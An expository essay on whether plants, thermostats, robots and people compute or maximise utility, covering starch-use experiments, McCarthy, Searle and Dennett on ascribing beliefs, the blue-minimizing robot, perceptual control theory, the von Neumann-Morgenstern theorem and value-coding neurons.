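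The plant can't sense the next dawn in advance, so it must get the time from somewhere else. Scialdone and colleagues tested a mutant whose *circadian clock*, the internal cycle that keeps time over the day, runs fast. Its starch ran out about 21 hours after dawn instead of 24. When darkness came early, the mutant used its starch more slowly, but the starch still ran out at about 21 hours. The mutant adjusted correctly for a dawn about three hours too early, much as a thermostat's chip subtracts correctly from a faulty sensor reading. *Regulatory principles and experimental approaches to the circadian control of starch turnover* describes a related experiment in which plants lived through days of different lengths, and their starch ran out about 24 hours after dawn whatever the real length of the day.

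The researchers also interrupted the night by switching the lights on 14 hours after dawn and off again at 19 hours, which raised the starch to about its level at the end of a normal day. Dividing 100 units by the 5 hours left gives a rate of 20 units an hour. A plant that had fixed its rate at the first dusk would continue at 8.3 units an hour and still have 58 units at dawn. The plants used starch faster after the interruption than before it, and faster than in a normal night. The researchers checked the activity of a clock gene to make sure the light hadn't reset the clock.

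The adjustment fails when darkness comes only 6 hours after dawn. The plant then uses its starch too fast, but after several such days in a row the rate is right.

### How a chemical reaction can divide

Scialdone and colleagues propose two molecules. The concentration of S is proportional to the amount of starch, and the concentration of T is proportional to the time until expected dawn. The division then takes place as follows:

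1. S attaches to the surface of a starch grain, where it allows the plant's enzymes to break down starch.
2. T binds to S on the surface and makes it come off.
3. The breakdown of starch depends on how much S is on the surface at any moment.

If we write [S] and [T] for the concentrations of the two molecules around the grain, the amount of S on its surface is proportional to

[S] / (1 + k[T])

where k measures how strongly T removes S. When k[T] is much larger than 1, we can ignore the 1, and the rate is proportional to [S]/[T]. For example, if k[T] is 48 with 12 hours to go, it is 24 with 6 hours to go. For the same amount of S, the rate is then 49/25 = 1.96 times as high, very close to the 2 that exact division would give. With 15 minutes to go, k[T] is only 1 and the reaction runs at half the correct rate. So the chemistry divides well for most of the night but not just before dawn.

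The plant must also destroy S in step with the starch, or the amount of S will no longer match the amount of starch left. If the starch breaks down too slowly compared with S, the model predicts that the plant will use only part of its starch each night, and the same percentage however much it had at dusk. Two mutants did this over successive nights, one using about 30 per cent of its starch each night and the other about 45 per cent.

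In a second version of the chemistry, the concentration of T is proportional to 1 ÷ (time until dawn), so it rises during the night. S and T now have to bind together before they can help break down starch, which makes the rate proportional to [S] × [T]. The result is the same quotient, but the clock already supplies the reciprocal and the reaction only multiplies. Both versions fit the data equally well, so, as with the procedures for finding a greatest common divisor, we can't tell which one the plant uses without looking at the intermediate steps.

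To find the parts involved, Scialdone and colleagues gave an early night to six mutants, each lacking a protein that helps break down starch. If the plants divide starch by the time until dawn, the rate, as a fraction of the starch at dusk, should be 16/12, or 1.33, times as high in a normal night as in an early one. Five mutants were consistent with this. The sixth, which lacked a protein called PWD, didn't adjust its rate to the early night. PWD adds phosphate groups to the surface of the starch, so the plant may combine its information about starch and time at that surface.

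### Models without division

*How plants manage food reserves at night* (Scialdone and Howard, 2015) describes a model by Feugier and Satake in which the clock makes starch production, starch breakdown and sugar export rise and fall in regular cycles. In the model, the plant never compares its starch with the time to dawn, but adjusts to longer or shorter days by shifting these cycles so that it runs short of sugar as little as possible.

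In this model, the rate of starch breakdown is the amount of starch multiplied by a factor β(t) that changes with time. Feugier and Satake noted that the starch falls in a straight line only if β(t) has the form 1 ÷ (time until dawn). Multiplying the starch by that factor gives the same rate as dividing it by the time left. With this factor, their model differs from the second chemical scheme mainly in leaving out the molecules. Whether we say that the plant divides then depends on whether we count the clock's production of the reciprocal as part of the division.

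Scialdone and Howard, who worked on the division model, object to the rest of the proposal. They say there is little good evidence that the clock directly controls how fast the plant makes starch, and that the timing of the clock's components seems to change little with day length.

Another question is when the plant does the division. Scialdone and Howard report that Seaton and colleagues compared models that recalculate the rate all night with models that set it each time the light goes off. All of them reproduced the results known at the time. The experiment with the interrupted night doesn't distinguish between them, because it included a second dusk, when the plant could have set a new rate. It rules out only the possibility that the plant sets the rate at the first dusk and never changes it. Plants that set the rate at dusk would cope better with mutations in the clock, but they couldn't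 correct for a reaction that ran too fast during the night.

Scialdone and colleagues explain the failure after 6 hours of light by supposing that T needs several hours after dawn to return to its high value. They assumed this partly to fit earlier results, but biologists can test it. If the plant recalculates continuously, the starch shouldn't fall in a straight line while T is resetting. Some measurements from around the expected dawn hint at this, though Scialdone and Howard say biologists need more frequent and precise ones.

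### Finding the quantities inside

The experiments on fielders and plants succeeded where they changed an input in a way that led the hypotheses to different predictions. It also helped that the changes were unnatural, because evolution or practice might supply a ready-made response to every usual night or fly ball, but probably not to five hours of light in the middle of the night or a ball whose path doesn't follow the law of gravity.

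We have better evidence about the internal process in the plant than in the fielder. Shading the leaves changes the amount of starch without affecting the clock, and the clock mutation changes the expected time of dawn without changing the actual time. In both cases, the rate of starch use changes as it would if the plant divided the amount of starch by the expected time until dawn. Nobody can make separate changes like these to the Moon's orbit. In the fielder experiments, the experimenters changed only what the fielders saw. A comparable experiment would change whatever in the brain carries the expected strength of gravity, while keeping the view of the ball the same.

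The case for the plant is still incomplete, because biologists hadn't identified S or T by the time of Scialdone and Howard's review in 2015. The plant's behaviour shows that something in it tracks its starch and something tracks the time, but researchers inferred the two molecules from the equation. If biologists found a molecule with the properties of T, they could add more of it during the night. The plant should then use starch more slowly under the first version of the chemistry and faster under the second.

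Scialdone and colleagues suggest that some animals may also divide their reserves by the time remaining. A male emperor penguin fasts for about four months while he incubates an egg, and his fat falls to a critical level at about the time the female should return. But natural selection could have matched the usual amount of fat to the usual length of the fast without giving the penguin any way to adjust how fast he uses it. Scialdone and colleagues cite no experiment in which a penguin started with less fat and used it more slowly.

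## Thermostats and cleaning robots described by utility functions

We can say that a plant divides its starch by the hours left until dawn without saying that it wants to survive the night. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was willing to ascribe wants and beliefs to something much simpler than a plant. He wrote in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs".

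McCarthy's thermostat switches like the metal-strip and digital ones, but with a margin of one degree instead of half a degree. He gives it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He gives it no beliefs about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo.

McCarthy calls such a description *legitimate* if it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and *useful* if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought ascribing beliefs to a thermostat was legitimate but of little use, since engineers understand thermostats without doing so. He also preferred to ascribe only as many beliefs as were needed to explain the behaviour, so he ascribed none to a stone.

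McCarthy's description doesn't specify how a thermostat gets from sensing to switching, so it fits both the metal strip and the chip. He adds that the internal structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" is part of our language, not the thermostat's. The description also leaves out the devices' memory, since at 20.0 °C each "believes" that the room is OK whether the heater is on or off.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, took McCarthy to mean that a "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in exactly the sense that people do. In his view, the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false. He acknowledges that he asserts this without argument, but he explains that people talk as McCarthy does because our tools extend our purposes, which makes it natural to describe them with metaphors about the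 mind. He also argues that what counts as mental can't depend on the observer, because anyone could then decide to treat hurricanes as minds.

In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy replied that he had never claimed that all machinery has beliefs. He said we should ascribe beliefs to a machine only where doing so is the best way to express what someone knows about it. For example, we can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so it will turn off the furnace. He compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1, which belong in the number system even though nobody would need numbers if no set had more than one member.

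The child's prediction will come true whether or not anything in the thermostat resembles a human belief. McCarthy's standard concerns what we can learn from a description, but Searle is asking about the thermostat itself. A thermostat can meet McCarthy's standard without having beliefs in Searle's sense or calculating anything.

### A lectern with beliefs

Dennett (1981) gave predictive success a larger role. *True Believers* describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we use its composition and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume it will work as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the *intentional stance*, we work out what a rational agent in its position ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett's examples include a thermostat that turns off the boiler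 once it "believes" the room is warm enough.

Dennett holds that anything really is a believer if the intentional stance gives us many reliable predictions of its behaviour. This seems to count too many things as believers. His own counterexample is the lectern in his lecture room, which we could describe as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. That description always correctly predicts that the lectern won't move. Dennett answers that we already knew the lectern would do nothing, and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people and chess computers, however, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

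That answer doesn't make belief depend on how clever the observer is, because the patterns in behavior exist whether or not anyone uses them to predict. Dennett imagines Martians who could predict every movement on Wall Street from particle physics. He says they would still miss a pattern if they didn't see that a broker could have placed the same order with many other movements of the fingers and voice, with the same effect on the market.

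The simple thermostat hardly has such a pattern, and Dennett doubts that its states are even about heat. The same control mechanism, attached to different inputs and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. In the digital thermostat, 1949 would then stand for an amount of water instead of 19.49 °C, much as relabelling turned an AND gate into an OR gate. Dennett then imagines adding an eye that can recognise shivering people, some geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition makes it harder to find another job the device could do without internal changes. So he thinks predictive success can tell us something about a system's internal organisation only when its behaviour is much richer than a thermostat's.

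### Three utility functions for one thermostat

A utility function looks more exact than a list of beliefs because it uses numbers. In a series of online arguments about thermostats and Roomba robot vacuums, one side held that a utility function can model any computable agent, meaning one whose outputs a program could work out from its inputs and internal state. At each moment, we list everything the agent could do, assign the highest number to what it actually does, and say that it chose the action with the highest number. The other side repeatedly asked for a thermostat's utility function.

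The easiest one to write down assigns 1 to whatever the thermostat does and 0 to everything else. If the room cools to 19.4 °C and the heater comes on, "on" had a utility of 1. If dirt on the contact keeps the heater off, "off" had a utility of 1. The thermostat maximises utility in both cases, and no observation could show otherwise, so the function predicts nothing. As with Putnam's labels for the rock, someone fills in the numbers after seeing what happens. (Economists' theorems about utility are more demanding, because some patterns of choice don't satisfy their conditions.)

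A more natural candidate is

U = −(T − 20)²

added up over time, where T is the room's temperature. It says that the thermostat "prefers" 20 °C and that large errors are much worse than small ones. This function does rule things out, and some of what it rules out is what thermostats do.

Suppose that the room has a smaller heater than before, which adds 2 degrees an hour, and that at midnight the temperature outside will fall from 5 °C to −10 °C for five hours. At 20 °C the room will then lose 3 degrees an hour, so it will cool even if the heater never stops. The room's equation gives these results, where the penalty is the squared distance from 20 °C added up hour by hour:

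| Heating before the frost | Room at midnight | Room at 5 a.m. | Penalty before midnight | Penalty during the frost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the room at 20 °C | 20.0 °C | 16.1 °C | 0 | 29.1 | 29.1 |
| Heat continuously from about 9.45 p.m. | 21.0 °C | 16.7 °C | 0.8 | 16.8 | 17.6 |

A system that represented the coming frost and maximised U would therefore preheat the room. Neither of our thermostats does this, because neither has any state that represents the outside weather, today's or tomorrow's.

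U also misdescribes the thermostat in steady weather. Smaller temperature swings always score better, so a device that maximised U would switch the heater as often as it could instead of letting the room drift by half a degree, as the thermostat does. Saying that the thermostat maximises U given a "belief" that the weather will never change therefore doesn't fully explain its behaviour.

We can try to repair this by adding a cost, c, for each heating cycle. If the room swings between m degrees above and m degrees below 20 °C, the average penalty per hour is about

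m²/3 + c/P

where P is the length of a cycle in hours. With the original heater and 5 °C outside, P is about 2.13m, and a cost of 0.18 makes 0.5 the best value of m, which is exactly what the thermostat uses. But we chose 0.18 to get that result. When it is 15 °C outside, the room cools more slowly and P is about 4.57m. The best margin is then about 0.39 °C, while the real thermostat still uses 0.5. We could change c with the weather as well, but each such change only copies into the function something we already knew about the thermostat.

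A third function uses only the present sensor reading and the present position of the switch:

| Sensor reading | Heater now | Utility of "on" next | Utility of "off" next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 19.5 °C | On or off | 1 | 0 |
| 19.5 to 20.5 °C | On | 1 | 0 |
| 19.5 to 20.5 °C | Off | 0 | 1 |
| Above 20.5 °C | On or off | 0 | 1 |

The table fits a working thermostat perfectly, and a thermostat with a dirty contact would violate it. But the table is just the switching rule with a 1 beside the required action, so it predicts nothing that the rule doesn't. The general recipe for modelling any computable agent has the same problem if we fix its numbers in advance, because we have to work out what the agent will do before we can assign them.

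One participant in the online arguments suggested a slightly different utility function, which gives positive utility to raising the temperature when it is too low and lowering it when it is too high. Unlike the switching rule, this function includes the effect on the room. We can test it by connecting the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets too cold, the contact closes as usual, the air conditioner starts and the room gets colder still. A device that maximized this utility would leave the air conditioner off.

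### A planet with preferences

The utility function that assigns 1 to whatever happens works equally well for a planet. It assigns 1 to the planet's actual path and 0 to all others. One critic similarly offered a "utility-based model of the universe", in which the actual universe has utility 1 and every other universe has utility 0.

We can also make a table like the thermostat's for the Moon. For each position and velocity, we assign 1 to the acceleration given by the law of gravity and 0 to every other acceleration. This function rules out many motions, but only because the law of gravity does.

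One participant argued seriously that a planet prefers to move as it does, since physicists can often describe a system's behaviour as minimizing some quantity. Others replied that the same motion maximizes or minimizes many different functions, depending on the constraints, and that nothing singles out one of them as the planet's preference. We couldn't even use the orbit to rule out that the planet wants to be a whale but can't become one, because a planet with that wish would follow the same path.

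Another participant proposed defining an agent by its internal process, as an algorithm that evaluates several possible outputs and picks the one that best satisfies its preferences. A planet does not do this, and neither do our two thermostats. The chip subtracts, so it plausibly computes, but it never assigns separate values to turning the heater on and turning it off.

A thermostat could use a utility function to choose its actions. Suppose its chip stores an equation for the room's temperature, the room is at 19.8 °C, and it is 5 °C outside. The chip predicts that in six minutes the room will be at about 20.05 °C with the heater on and 19.65 °C with it off. It calculates the utility −(T − 20)² for each predicted temperature T, gets about −0.003 and −0.12, and turns the heater on. An engineer could find both predictions and both utilities in the chip's memory. If the engineer replaced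 the stored value for the heater's effect with a false one, the thermostat would start to make bad choices, even though the sensor, heater and utility function were unchanged.

### The robot that shoots blue things

Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot that could mislead an observer in the same way. It rolls forward, sweeps its camera across the scene, and fires a laser at any area whose blue value is above a threshold. Someone who watched it destroy blue objects would conclude that its goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the world.

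Alexander then adds a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object into the room. The robot ignores the projector and shoots the hologram every time, with no effect. Next, someone fits the robot's camera with a lens that inverts colours, so yellow things appear blue. The robot starts shooting yellow things, and it doesn't resist the lens or correct for it.

One could still describe the robot as pursuing a goal by making the goal more complicated, for example "minimise whatever looks blue to the present camera, except holograms". Alexander compares this to overfitting, which means fitting a curve so closely to existing data points that it no longer predicts new ones. He concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". If the government built it to attack terrorists in blue uniforms, destroying the terrorists was the government's goal, and the robot's program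 only instructs it to find blue and shoot.

The holograms show that the robot doesn't choose its actions by their real effect on the amount of blue, but they don't show that it has no utility function. In a comment, Wei Dai imagines a second robot that represents the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. This robot compares outcomes, but its predictions are so crude that it behaves just like the first and shoots the hologram too. An engineer could tell the robots apart because only the second stores a prediction about what a shot will do. If the engineer changed that prediction so that a blue cell stays blue after a shot, the second robot would have no reason to fire.

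The second robot's goal could be described as either fewer blue things in the world or fewer blue cells in its grid. As long as it can only shoot, both goals lead to the same actions. They would lead to different actions if it could also put a yellow filter over its own camera and predict the result. Another commenter points out that if the utility function doesn't require the grid to match reality, the filter is as good a solution as the laser.

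### What a Roomba is for and what it controls

A similar disagreement about purposes arose over Roombas. One participant said that a Roomba behaves as if it values clean rooms, because its purpose is to clean them. Another, who owned one, explained that a sensor detects unusually dirty patches and the machine keeps going over each patch until it is no longer filthy. But nothing in it registers whether the whole room is clean, and it stops only when the battery runs down or someone turns it off. The owner concluded that the machine's own purpose was to remove heavy dirt, and that getting the room clean was only his purpose. He was happy to say that a Roomba would have that purpose too if it tracked the area it had covered and the time since it last found dirt, so that it could continue until the room was clean.

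His opponent called this hair-splitting. On the mechanistic account, the designers' intentions are enough to give a Roomba the function of cleaning rooms. But predicting when it will stop requires knowing which quantities affect its behaviour, and the designers' intentions don't determine that.

The owner recommended a way to find out, the *test for the controlled variable*. It comes from perceptual control theory, a psychological theory that treats behaviour as the control of what an organism perceives. *To Mix or Not To Mix?*, a paper on evaluating psychological therapies, sets out the steps:

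1. Guess which quantity the system is controlling.
2. Disturb that quantity.
3. See whether the system removes the effect of the disturbance. If it doesn't, reject the guess and try another.

Suppose we guess that a thermostat controls a room's temperature. To test this, we open a window, which doubles the rate at which the room loses heat. It is 5 °C outside, and the original heater, which used to run about 38 per cent of the time, now runs about 75 per cent. The room stays between 19.5 and 20.5 °C. If the heater had kept to its old schedule, the room would have cooled towards 12.5 °C. The thermostat has prevented nearly all of that cooling, so we can keep our guess. We would have to reject the guess that it controls the heater's running time, because the running time doubled and nothing brought it back down.

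McCarthy's candle is another disturbance. Placed under the thermostat, it warms the sensor, so the heater stays off and the room gets cold. The thermostat therefore controls the temperature at its sensor, and controls the room's temperature only as long as the two match. This agrees with the theory's emphasis on perception. *Control blindness*, a paper on how people misread one another's intentions, illustrates that emphasis with someone adjusting a shower to keep the water feeling as warm as they want.

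Going by the owner's description, the older Roomba should pass the test for removing the dirt beneath it but fail the test for keeping the room clean. If we scatter crumbs where it is working, it will go over them until they are gone, but it will find crumbs in a corner it has already cleaned only if its route happens to take it back there.

Unlike the trivial utility function, the test also separates a thermostat from the Moon, because nothing brings the Moon back after a nudge. A marble in a bowl is a harder case, since it rolls back to the bottom after a nudge. But under a steady push the marble rests partway up the side, while the thermostat holds the room near 20 °C for as long as the window is open. The difference is partly a matter of degree, because Watt's governor also left some error in the engine's speed when the load increased.

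*Living Control Systems*, a paper about honeybees, applies the theory to the knee jerk. A doctor's tap below the kneecap stretches the thigh muscle, and the kick that follows opposes the stretch. The reflex may therefore be controlling the muscle's length, even though it looks like a fixed response to a stimulus.

The metal strip and the chip pass the test equally well, but only the chip subtracts, so passing isn't evidence of calculation. The test also doesn't identify a utility function. It can show that a thermostat keeps its sensor near 20 °C, but −(T − 20)², −|T − 20| and countless other functions all have their maximum at 20 °C.

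### When the description is worth having

Defenders of utility functions in the online arguments said that a description can be useful even if it is trivial. They argued that describing an agent with a utility function and beliefs separates what stays fixed from what changes with its surroundings. They said this lets us see which outcomes the agent will steer toward and compare its values with those of other agents.

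One critic agreed that this works for people. A person can do an enormous number of things, so if we know that someone wants to catch a train, we can ignore nearly all of them. A thermostat can only turn a heater on or off, so there is little to narrow down. If the digital thermostat covers temperatures from 0 to 40 °C in hundredths of a degree, its 4,001 possible readings and two switch positions make 8,002 cases. The switching rule already covers them in three lines, and the utility table takes four. In Dennett's chess example, by contrast, a typical position allows very many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen have any merit. Assuming that the program wants to win therefore rules out most of the moves, even if we know nothing about how the program works.

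The description compresses behaviour when a short statement of the goal, fixed in advance, replaces separate rules for many situations. Another critic doubted that this is true of people. He thought predicting someone with a utility function would take more information than predicting them from a plain account of their interests and tolerances.

Even a thermostat can meet the condition if we consider thermostats as a class. McCarthy pointed out that the beliefs he ascribes vary less from one thermostat to another than the mechanisms that measure the temperature. "Keeps the room within half a degree of 20 °C" is true of the metal strip, the chip and any other design a manufacturer might substitute, so a householder can replace one with another without knowing how either works. McCarthy also used such descriptions to look for faults. When it was too hot upstairs in his house, he asked whether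 the upstairs thermostat wrongly "believed" it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat was wrong about the water temperature. Neither was mistaken. A controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck.

We can also learn something from comparing two devices' goals that we couldn't learn from either device's mechanism alone. Suppose one thermostat runs a heater and aims at 21 °C, while another in the same room runs an air conditioner and aims at 18 °C, each with a margin of half a degree. At 19.5 °C both machines are on. If the room warms, the heater may switch off but the air conditioner will stay on, and the reverse is true if the room cools. Someone who knows only the two targets and the margin can predict that at least one machine will always be running.

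## People whose choices fit a utility function

When Ana chose between tea, coffee and water, any three numbers in the right order could serve as her utilities, but that is no longer true when chance is involved. Suppose a faulty drinks machine has one button that always gives coffee, and another that gives tea 60 per cent of the time and water otherwise. To predict which button Ana will press, we need to know how much she prefers each drink to the next, as well as how she ranks them.

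The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get this information from a person's choices. Their theorem, from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), gives conditions under which the person's choices fit a utility function even when the outcomes are uncertain.

### The theorem

The theorem concerns *lotteries*, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. A sure coffee counts as a lottery with a 100 per cent chance of coffee. Ana's preferences have to satisfy four axioms, given here in a form close to Abram Demski's summary for the Alignment Forum:

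1. *Completeness.* For any lotteries L and M, Ana prefers L, prefers M or is indifferent between them.
2. *Transitivity.* If L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
3. *Continuity.* If M lies between L and N in her ranking, there is some probability p for which M is exactly as good as a chance p of L and otherwise N.
4. *Independence.* L is at least as good as M just in case a chance p of L and otherwise N is at least as good as a chance p of M and otherwise N, for any N and any p above zero.

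If all four hold, there is a function u that gives each outcome a number, and Ana ranks the lotteries by their *expected utility*:

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + ...

Here p₁ is the probability of outcome x₁, and so on. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries this way satisfies the axioms. *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026) and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) give proofs that a computer can check line by line, so the mathematics isn't in dispute.

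Suppose Ana is indifferent between the machine's two buttons. We can set u(tea) = 1 and u(water) = 0. A 60 per cent chance of tea and a 40 per cent chance of water then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Since Ana is indifferent, u(coffee) must also be 0.6.

We can predict other choices from this one fact. Suppose X is a 50 per cent chance of tea and Y is an 80 per cent chance of coffee, with water otherwise in both cases. Since a coffee is as good to Ana as a 60 per cent chance of tea, independence lets us replace the coffee in Y with that chance. Y is then as good as a 48 per cent chance of tea (0.8 × 0.6), so Ana should choose X.

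We can multiply the utilities 0, 0.6 and 1 by any positive number, then add the same number to all three, and they will still fit the same choices. Multiplying by 50 and adding 20 gives 20 for water, 50 for coffee and 70 for tea, and X still beats Y, by 45 to 44. On every permitted scale, coffee lies 60 per cent of the way from water to tea, so the utilities 3, 2 and 1, which put it halfway, no longer fit.

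An expected-utility function that fits a person's choices may not exist, unlike the trivial function that gives a utility of 1 to whatever a thermostat does. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first pair with a 75 per cent chance of nothing mixed into both options, so these people violate independence. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, their first choice requires u($3,000) to be more than 0.8 × u($4,000), and their second requires it to be less.

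### Four ways to choose X

Ana's choices can satisfy every axiom without her calculating an expected utility. If every probability is a multiple of 10 per cent, there are 66 lotteries over her three drinks, which make 2,145 pairs. We could write her choice from each pair in a table, mark the 22 ties, and build a machine that looks up its choices there. The machine would choose between these lotteries exactly as Ana does, without containing any utilities. A table covering every possible probability would be infinite, but a person makes only a finite number of choices.

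Here are four procedures that all choose X over Y:

| Procedure | What it involves for X and Y |
|---|---|
| Look up the pair | Find the entry, which is "X" |
| Score each lottery | X scores 0.50 and Y scores 0.48 |
| Compare drink by drink | X has 50 points more tea. Y has 80 points more coffee, which count for 80 × 0.6 = 48 |
| Take the lottery with more tea, and if they have the same, the one with more coffee | X has some tea and Y has none |

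Comparing two lotteries drink by drink always gives the same answer as scoring each one, because the difference between two sums equals the sum of the differences. But someone who compares them drink by drink never works out a total for either lottery.

The rule of taking more tea isn't equivalent to scoring. It violates continuity, since even a tiny chance of tea would beat a sure coffee. But it conflicts with Ana's utilities in only 308 of the 2,145 pairs, so an observer who saw a handful of choices could easily mistake someone following the rule for someone maximising expected utility.

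Psychologists have proposed many such rules, or *heuristics*, for how people really choose. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, give the example of the *priority heuristic*. For gambles that can only win money, it works like this:

1. Compare the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, take the gamble with the better one.
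2. Otherwise, compare the chances of the worst outcome. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the lower chance.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the larger top prize.

Someone who follows this rule takes the sure $3,000, because the worst outcome of the alternative is nothing. In the second pair, both gambles can win nothing, and the chances of that, 75 and 80 per cent, are too close to decide the matter, so the person chooses the gamble for $4,000. The rule therefore reproduces the pattern that no utility function can fit. In other situations, rules without utilities produce nearly the same choices as maximisation. Steven Piantadosi and Hayden reported in 2015 that this happens under many conditions, and Hayden (2025), in *Compare first, evaluate later*, says that choices made with heuristics can be almost indistinguishable from the best possible ones except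 in rare cases.

### Billiard players and leaves

Friedman (1953) gave economists a well-known reason not to worry about which procedure people use. He argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* that we should judge a hypothesis by its predictions, even if its assumptions are unrealistic. One of his examples is the hypothesis that each leaf on a tree positions itself as if it sought as much sunlight as possible, knew the laws that determine how much light reaches each place, and could move at once to any free spot. The hypothesis predicts that leaves will be denser on the sunny side, as they usually are, even though leaves don't know or seek anything.

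In Friedman's example, an expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the formulas for the balls' paths and could calculate with them almost instantly. Friedman was confident in this hypothesis because he thought players wouldn't be experts unless they could somehow reach much the same result, whether or not they did the calculation. He applied the same reasoning to firms that behave as if they maximised their profits.

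This is a good defence of using such hypotheses to predict, but the predictions can fail when conditions change. If we turn a potted tree round, the hypothesis predicts that its leaves will move at once to the new sunny side. Real leaves mostly stay where they are until the tree grows new ones, so the prediction is wrong for some weeks. If someone fits a billiard table with bouncier cushions and tells the players exactly how bouncy they are, a player who calculates can adjust on the next shot, while one who relies on practice will probably miss a few times. The catching experiments used altered gravity for a similar reason.

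Utility functions can fail in this way too. Hayden and Niv discuss the *St Petersburg game*, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $1 if heads comes up on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. Each ending adds 50 cents to the average prize, and there are infinitely many endings, so the average is infinite. Yet people won't pay even $10 to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli explained this by supposing that the utility of money grows more slowly than the amount, like a logarithm.

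Hayden and Niv object that a utility function that fits people's choices in this game has to level off so fast that it doesn't fit their choices elsewhere. For example, if someone's utility is simply the logarithm of the prize, the game is worth exactly $2 to them. But the same function makes an even chance of $100 or $1 worth only $10, so this person would rather have $11 for certain. Few people would agree. (Bernoulli took the logarithm of a person's whole wealth, which has less extreme results.)

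Friedman could answer that a hypothesis only has to work in the circumstances economists intend it for. That is fair, but economists also want to predict what will happen under a new tax or in a new kind of market. If they don't know how people choose, they have little basis for deciding whether the old utility function will still apply.

### A summary of choices or a quantity in the mind

Philosophers and economists also disagree about what Ana's 0.6 refers to. Okasha's *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2016) contrasts two readings. Economists typically adopt the *behaviouristic* reading, on which utilities merely represent a person's preferences. Philosophers typically adopt the *mentalistic* reading, on which utilities are psychologically real, so 0.6 might measure how strongly Ana wants coffee.

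On either reading, we can use 0.6 to predict what Ana will do next. If the number measures a desire, we can also say that she took the coffee because of its utility. We can't say that if it only summarises her choices.

The theorem can't establish the mentalistic reading on its own. Suppose Ana's liking for coffee is halfway between her liking for water and for tea, but she dislikes taking chances, so she won't give up a sure coffee for less than a 60 per cent chance of tea. Her choices again give coffee a utility of 0.6, and that number combines her taste in drinks with her attitude to risk. Someone who likes coffee more and doesn't mind risk could have the same utility for it.

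Okasha concludes that the mentalistic reading is better for describing how people choose, but that we need the behaviouristic one to say how they should choose. One possible reason for the second claim comes from the theorem. If utilities only summarise preferences, anyone who accepts the four axioms as standards of sensible choice has already accepted that a sensible person maximises expected utility. But if utilities are strengths of desire, we still need a reason why Ana should go by their average rather than, say, avoid the worst case.

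Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the mentalistic reading for economics as a science. They compare preferences and beliefs to electrons, which physicists accept because theories that mention electrons explain what physicists observe. They also deny that economists should replace these mental states with brain processes. So on their view Ana can really have the preference even if no neuron carries the number 0.6.

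*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* (2020) raises a problem for views of this kind. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour. The paper argues that functionalist hypotheses about choice amount to no more than hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. If so, the machine with the table has Ana's preferences as much as she does, and mentalists and behaviourists disagree less than they think. A mentalist who wants to exclude the machine has to add a requirement about what happens inside it.

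### Neurons that track value

Many neuroscientists have assumed that the brain contains something like utilities. According to Washington University School of Medicine in St Louis, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad found the first concrete evidence for this in 2006. They recorded the activity of neurons in monkeys' *orbitofrontal cortex*, an area just above the eyes, while the monkeys chose between juices.

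The method resembles the one we used for Ana. Suppose a monkey is equally willing to take one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice. The researchers then count a drop of grape as worth three of apple, and look for neurons whose firing follows this scale. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) describes three groups that such experiments have identified:

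- *offer value* cells, whose firing follows the value of one of the juices on offer;
- *chosen value* cells, whose firing follows the value of whatever the monkey chooses, so that one drop of grape and three of apple produce the same response;
- *chosen juice* cells, whose firing depends on which juice the monkey chooses.

In the 2006 study, the cells that tracked value did so regardless of which side a juice appeared on or which movement the monkey made to get it. This is evidence against the suggestion that the cells were only preparing a movement to the left or right.

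Hayden and Niv deny that the brain normally chooses by giving each option its own value on a common scale, though they don't rule out that it can calculate values when it has to. Their most general objection is that researchers infer value from choices. Anything that influences choices, such as how much attention an option attracts, will therefore rise and fall with the inferred value, and so will the firing of any neuron that responds to that influence.

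They also point out that experiments often use only a few options. If a neuron that has nothing to do with value responds to three pictures at three different rates, there are six possible orders for those rates. In two of them, the rates rise or fall steadily with value, so a third of such neurons will seem to follow value by chance. In real recordings, some cells' firing rates rise with value and others' fall, but most show no relation to it.

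This objection is weaker where the experimenters vary the amount of each juice, since the firing then has to follow a whole series of amounts. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) mentions other evidence against it. Some neurons respond less to the smell of a juice after the animal has drunk its fill of that juice, even though the smell is the same and the animal just wants the juice less.

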